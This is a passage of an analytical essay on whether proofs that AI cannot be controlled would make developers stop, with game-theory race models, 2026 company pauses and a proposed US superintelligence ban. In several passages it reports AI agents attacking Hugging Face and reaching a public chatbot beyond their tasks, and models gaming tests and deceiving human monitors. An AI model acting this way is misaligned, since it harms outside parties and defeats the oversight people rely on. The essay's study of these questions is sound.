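Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI. The company's summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. It attributes hallucinations to the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than one that declines to answer.

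OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher if only right answers count. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. With one point deducted for each, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51. A model that declined every question would score zero, higher than both. Even the newer model was therefore still guessing too often, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

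Developers have thus partly dropped the requirement that a model always answer, and they accept the errors that remain. But at least one company has withdrawn a model over such errors. In November 2022 Meta took down its public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it invented plausible nonsense. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks later, had a similar fault.

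In Europe, false statements about people also raise a legal problem, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, partly because of its inaccuracy, as noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* recounts. The authority let OpenAI restore the service about a month later. People could now request the deletion of false information about themselves, but OpenAI had told the authority that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being.

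noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), the group said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because it could not correct the data. The theorists had chosen birthdays as their standard example of a fact that a model can't infer. But their result does not excuse a company from teaching the model to decline the question.

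A worse case followed in Norway, where ChatGPT generated a claim that a real man had murdered two of his children. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, reported in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling noyb's complaint. He also raises the preliminary question of whether every invented statement about a person counts as personal data.

European courts have not settled the matter either. Italy's data protection authority issued an order against OpenAI in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled it in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the authority lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations.

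Canada's regulators went further. On 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts published the results of a joint investigation (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). They found that ChatGPT's original training had broken Canadian privacy law, and accuracy was one of several failings (MLT Aikins, *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT*). The federal commissioner nevertheless called the complaint "conditionally resolved" (Daily Sabah, *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*).

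Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* lists the conditions. OpenAI has to explain more clearly how users can challenge the accuracy of answers. It also has to test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives who are not public figures themselves. OpenAI had already retired the models in question, but the product stayed on the market.

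### Safeguards were easier to withhold than products

| Accepted limit | Basis | Main response | What firms held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score meets every standard of fairness | Theorem | Choose one standard, or warn judges | Northpointe defended COMPAS |
| Prompt injection may never be fully solved | Infeasibility judgement | Accept the risk, with confirmations and optional restrictions | Anthropic delayed general release of a browser agent |
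| Capable attackers can remove watermarks | Theorem, with realistic assumptions | Require marks only as far as feasible | OpenAI kept back a text watermark |
| Language models make false statements | Theorems about base models or artificial truths | Train models to decline more often, and let people object | Meta took down Galactica |

None of these firms permanently gave up a successful product because of an accepted limit. Galactica came closest, but it was a free demonstration, and Meta withdrew it in response to public ridicule, before either of the proofs about hallucination existed. OpenAI was more willing to give up safeguards. It withheld its watermark, and in July 2023 it withdrew a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was too inaccurate, while continuing to sell the model that wrote the text.

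The difference makes commercial sense because a chatbot can earn money despite its mistakes, while a detector earns very little and its mistakes can get innocent students into trouble. If someone proved that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI, companies, like research funders, might respond by spending less on control.

Regulators also used the limits to decide how much they could reasonably demand. In Britain, a test of technical feasibility held back a government that wanted to impose scanning of encrypted messages. A similar test in the European and Californian marking rules excuses developers from measures the public might have wanted. Italy's authority let ChatGPT return without a way to correct false statements. If a law required developers to keep AI under control as far as technically feasible, a proof that full control was impossible would weaken that duty.

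These decisions were easier because most individual failures were small and often correctable. A user can check a birthday, and a defendant can appeal a sentence. Regulators would have less reason to accept the remaining risk if a single failure could be irreversible. David C's advice to keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the risk comes closest to rejecting it, but companies are free to ignore that advice.

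## Whether competing developers would stop

The last step of the four-step argument is that developers stop. A company that doubted it could control its next system would have a strong reason to stop, but it would also have to consider what its rivals would do in the meantime. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when the fear of falling behind outweighs the fear of losing control.

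### A race between two developers

Suppose that two developers must each choose whether to build a very advanced AI system or hold back. Let *c* be the chance that people could control the system. The results, in arbitrary units, are these:

- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- If somebody builds the system and people can control it, the winner gets 100 and the other developer loses 20.
- If somebody builds it and people can't control it, both lose 1,000.
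- If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the second builder adds no risk.

A developer that builds alone can expect 100*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*), or 1,100*c* − 1,000. One that holds back while the other builds can expect 980*c* − 1,000. If both build, each gets an average of 40 when control succeeds, halfway between 100 and −20, so each can expect 1,040*c* − 1,000.

| What a developer can expect | *c* = 0.95 | *c* = 0.8 | *c* = 0 |
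|---|---|---|---|
| Build while the other holds back | 45 | −120 | −1,000 |
| Hold back while the other holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the other builds | −12 | −168 | −1,000 |
| Hold back while the other builds | −69 | −216 | −1,000 |

At *c* = 0.95, each developer does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Building yields 45 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −12 instead of −69 if the other builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers build and each expects to lose 12, although each would get 0 if both held back.

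At *c* = 0.8, each developer prefers to hold back if the other does. But a developer that expects its rival to build will build too, since building then yields −168 and holding back yields −216. So even developers who agree about the danger will stop only if they trust each other to stop.

At *c* = 0, nobody gains by building.

A developer gains from building alone only if *c* is above 10/11, about 91 per cent. Above about 96 per cent, both developers would expect to do better in a race than under mutual restraint. Everyone else might still prefer restraint, because a catastrophe would harm them too and they might not share in the prize.

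### What a theorem would change

A theorem that nobody can *guarantee* control shows only that the probability of control is below 1. A developer that puts this probability at 0.95 already believes that, so the theorem gives it no reason to change its plans.

Now suppose someone publishes a much stronger theorem implying that *c* is zero. One developer reads the proof and accepts it. The other decides that the assumptions don't describe its own system, still puts *c* at 0.95, and builds. The developer who accepts the proof now expects to lose 1,000 whether it builds or not, so stopping would leave it no worse off but would not save anyone. If it has even a 1 per cent doubt about the proof, building looks slightly better than stopping, at −989.6 compared with −990.2.

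One developer who does not accept the impossibility proof is enough to keep the race going, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will not accept it. If ten developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting the proof, the chance that all ten would accept it would be about 35 per cent.

A much weaker finding could still help. When *c* is 0.95, each developer would gain by breaking a mutual promise to hold back, so they would need inspectors and penalties. If new evidence persuaded both to lower *c* to 0.8, neither would want to break the promise, and each would only need to believe that the other would keep it. Researchers who want developers to stop may therefore achieve more by showing that control is unlikely in practice than by proving that no guarantee exists.

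### Questioning the assumptions

In the example, the loss from a catastrophe is only ten times the value of the prize. If it were a thousand times as large, building alone would be worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe were above 99.9 per cent. But the size of the loss makes no difference to a developer whose rival is already building, because in the example a second builder doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

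That assumption is doubtful because two companies in a close race have reason to rush their safety tests. At *c* = 0.95, a second builder would do better to hold back if it reduced the chance of control by more than about 5.5 percentage points.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this pressure to hurry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

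Suppose that both teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. The follower can win only by taking less care than *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will cut corners to win if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader's level of care can therefore be only *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (*d*) of 0.3 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, its AI has at most a 60 per cent chance of being safe. If the teams mind losing as much as they mind disaster, *e* is 1 and that chance falls to 30 per cent.

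Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race to build AI can become more dangerous when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's progress. A team that knows exactly how far ahead its rival is can work out how much care it would have to give up to win. Companies that publish measurements of their progress might therefore make the race more dangerous unless they also agree on limits.

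In their model, a team that takes full care always produces a safe AI, so the model cannot represent a proof that control is impossible. Teams also cannot choose to stop. The model shows how developers could lose control through haste even if control were achievable, whereas the two-developer example is about whether they would start at all.

Both models leave out that real companies make many decisions over several years and can respond when a rival pauses. Companies are also not single decision-makers, because their employees can object or leave. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, but only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, and a training run is much harder to detect than CFCs in the air.

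### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies began making conditional commitments well before 2026. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if its ability to train more powerful models outpaced its safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would define themselves.

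Anthropic originally promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because in the two-developer example a company that holds back alone gets the worst result at both 0.95 and 0.8. But the new condition depends on competitors' progress, so better evidence about whether people can control AI would not trigger it.

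In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, described this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. That forecast may be right, but in the example, developers should make this kind of promise at *c* = 0.8, where they want to stop together but not alone.

### The pauses of summer and autumn

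In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their assigned task. Anthropic and others had similar but less severe incidents.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this training method, models earn rewards for passing tests. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

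OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending both training and testing of its most capable models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. OpenAI itself would therefore decide when the pause ended, much as DuPont had reserved the right to judge the evidence about CFCs.

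These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will stop for a while without a legal order and without knowing whether its rivals will stop too. They also suggest why incidents lead companies to pause when theorems might not. The chief executive in von Wendt's imagined hearing could say that a theorem's assumptions did not fit his system, but OpenAI could hardly say that about something its own agents had done. OpenAI could also repair the problem the incident revealed and then resume, whereas a theorem would give a company no such point at which to resume.

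### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that linked to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

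Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify its safety practices. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

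He thought calls in 2023 for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from them, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His case for slowing down therefore depends on control being achievable. If somebody proved that no amount of research could achieve it, two extra years would only postpone the choice between stopping and accepting the risk. The proof would weaken the case for slowing down and strengthen the case for a ban, and it is hard to predict which effect would matter more to a company that already prefers slowing down.

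*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The law would also stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the delay did not follow a particular incident and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

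METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If so, Anthropic could lose about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay the previous year, but it would also have less time before its models became dangerous.

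Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 and wrote that the driver needs to stop the car.

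He supposed, optimistically, that a self-improving AI would take six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days, and less in practice because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The law that Amodei wants would cause a serious delay by making every leading company wait 60 to 90 days per generation, or 360 to 540 days in total, but Congress would have to pass it.

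Tech Trenches instead complains that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and the company decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay was also not entirely new, since Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month, to protect its models from theft, in a document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

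Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they evidently did not regard it as a disaster.

### Whether a careful developer should stay in the race

Amodei thinks a company that fears AI can still have reason to build it, because the size of the risk depends on who builds the system and how. He describes a "race to the top" in which a careful company that leads can show that safer practices are possible, and its rivals then copy them to attract staff and customers.

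The two-developer example leaves this out because it gives both developers' systems the same *c*. Suppose instead that people would have a 0.9 chance of controlling a careful developer's system and a 0.7 chance of controlling a careless developer's. If the careless developer is going to build anyway, the careful developer's expected value is −314 if it holds back and −162 if it joins. Joining is better because the careful developer might win, and the size of the improvement makes this a respectable argument for joining.

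But if the careful developer joins, both developers may hurry. If joining reduced each developer's chance of keeping control by more than about 15 percentage points, the careful developer would do better to stay out. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured whether the added haste outweighs the benefit of a careful developer taking part. The argument also gives a careful developer no reason to build if everyone else has stopped, since building would then have an expected value of −10, compared with 0 for not building.

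### OpenAI's proposed limit

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

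Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that tried to do what people wanted could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding. Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about superintelligence. Altman and Brockman conclude that developers should stop at whatever level people can still supervise, and raise that level as safeguards improve. Of the four responses to an impossibility result, they favor restricting the cases.

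The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached this limit. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 4, for example, means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

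Perplexity is convenient because it changes smoothly as models improve. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its system much more capable in other ways. OpenAI published the trend in its scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

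The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it must make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports.

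### The White House

A government could remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but President Trump has refused to slow AI down. At the United Nations in September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). That describes the race reasonably well if *c* is close to 1, but if people can't control the system, the winner loses 1,000 like everyone else.

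On 29 September Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its measures are meant to improve how companies supervise their work, and a company could follow all of them without slowing down.

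Supervision may also be weaker than promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to embedded evaluators but wrote that neither company was giving the evaluators the full access of an employee, because both had trade secrets to protect. If evaluators can't see enough to confirm that a company has stopped, its rivals have less reason to trust it.

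Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes national security measures, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed going much further, with bills to ban superintelligent AI amid growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

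The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It would permanently ban superintelligence, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban that could be lifted later.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is difficult to pin down. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models might meet that description. According to The Standard, the bill itself sets a stricter test, requiring a system to surpass people in most fields. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

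The bill would also ban weaker systems that show what it calls precursor characteristics. These include evading commands to shut down, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and improving themselves repeatedly, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*.

The bill's temporary pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Developers could not train or modify such models, or deploy ones they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval to deploy these models, whereas now they can deploy them by default.

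Under a proposed US bill, company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals who don't work for a company (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. The government could also dissolve a company and seize its assets.

In the two-developer example, penalties like these would work. At *c* = 0.95, a developer gains 45 by building alone and 57 by building when the other does, so a penalty of more than 57 would make it hold back in either case. But the law could punish only developers within reach of American courts. If a foreign rival kept building, an American company that held back would be left with −69, the worst result in that column.

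Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement. The objection is strongest if China is close behind and people can probably control AI. If *c* is near zero, a company loses almost nothing more by letting a foreign rival win.

The sponsors based their case on the danger and on the industry's own statements. Sanders compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic, and told reporters it would be irresponsible to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they "acknowledge they are losing control".

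The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, said a pause and a ban should top their agenda on the first day. But both bills were still in committee, and bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Not all advocates of AI safety support the plan either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but called for a more measured approach. Even if the bill passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Unless he changes his mind, the bill is therefore very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

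### The reasons that people gave

| Decision or proposal in 2026 | Stated or reported reason | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September | Security incidents | When OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards |
| Amodei's call to slow down | AI's growing role in building AI, and the Hugging Face attack | When safety work has kept up |
| Anthropic's training delay | A higher standard of safety, with no particular incident | January 2027, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
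| OpenAI's proposed limits | People could not control a system far beyond their understanding, and monitoring gets harder | Limits rise as safeguards improve |
| The Sanders–Casar bill | The danger of catastrophe, and leaders' own admissions | Pause ends when a new department has rules; the ban is permanent |

None of these reasons was a theorem or a survey of experts, but an individual expert, Pachocki, did have some influence at OpenAI. Altman and Brockman's proposal built on an essay he had published on 22 November, in which he called for developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. As chief scientist, he already had the kind of institutional position that Haas thought experts needed, and his proposal would let the company carry on.

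Less senior employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to do more. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their tests, and that the most advanced internal models were giving deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

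IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people would "in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a judgement of infeasibility from someone who has presumably seen the systems. But the sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't assess their expertise or tell how many colleagues disagree.

Democratic politicians responded at once. Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz said it would be "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI agreed to stop training. Anthropic answered that it might slow down or hold models back even when that was costly, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

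Six days later, Amodei said under what condition Anthropic would stop. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, unlike Anthropic's policy since February and its pledge in June. It comes closer than any other company statement to the last step of the four-step argument.

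A theorem proving that nobody can guarantee control of AI would not lead Anthropic to stop, because Amodei already accepts that the risk can never be zero. Anthropic would have to believe that the risk could not be made small, and Amodei does not specify how small it must be or what evidence would persuade the company's leaders. thezvi points out that Amodei also doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

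If Amodei and Altman both kept their word and accepted a proof that control was impossible, their companies would be like the two developers at *c* = 0, where neither gains by building. Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers would also have to accept the proof.
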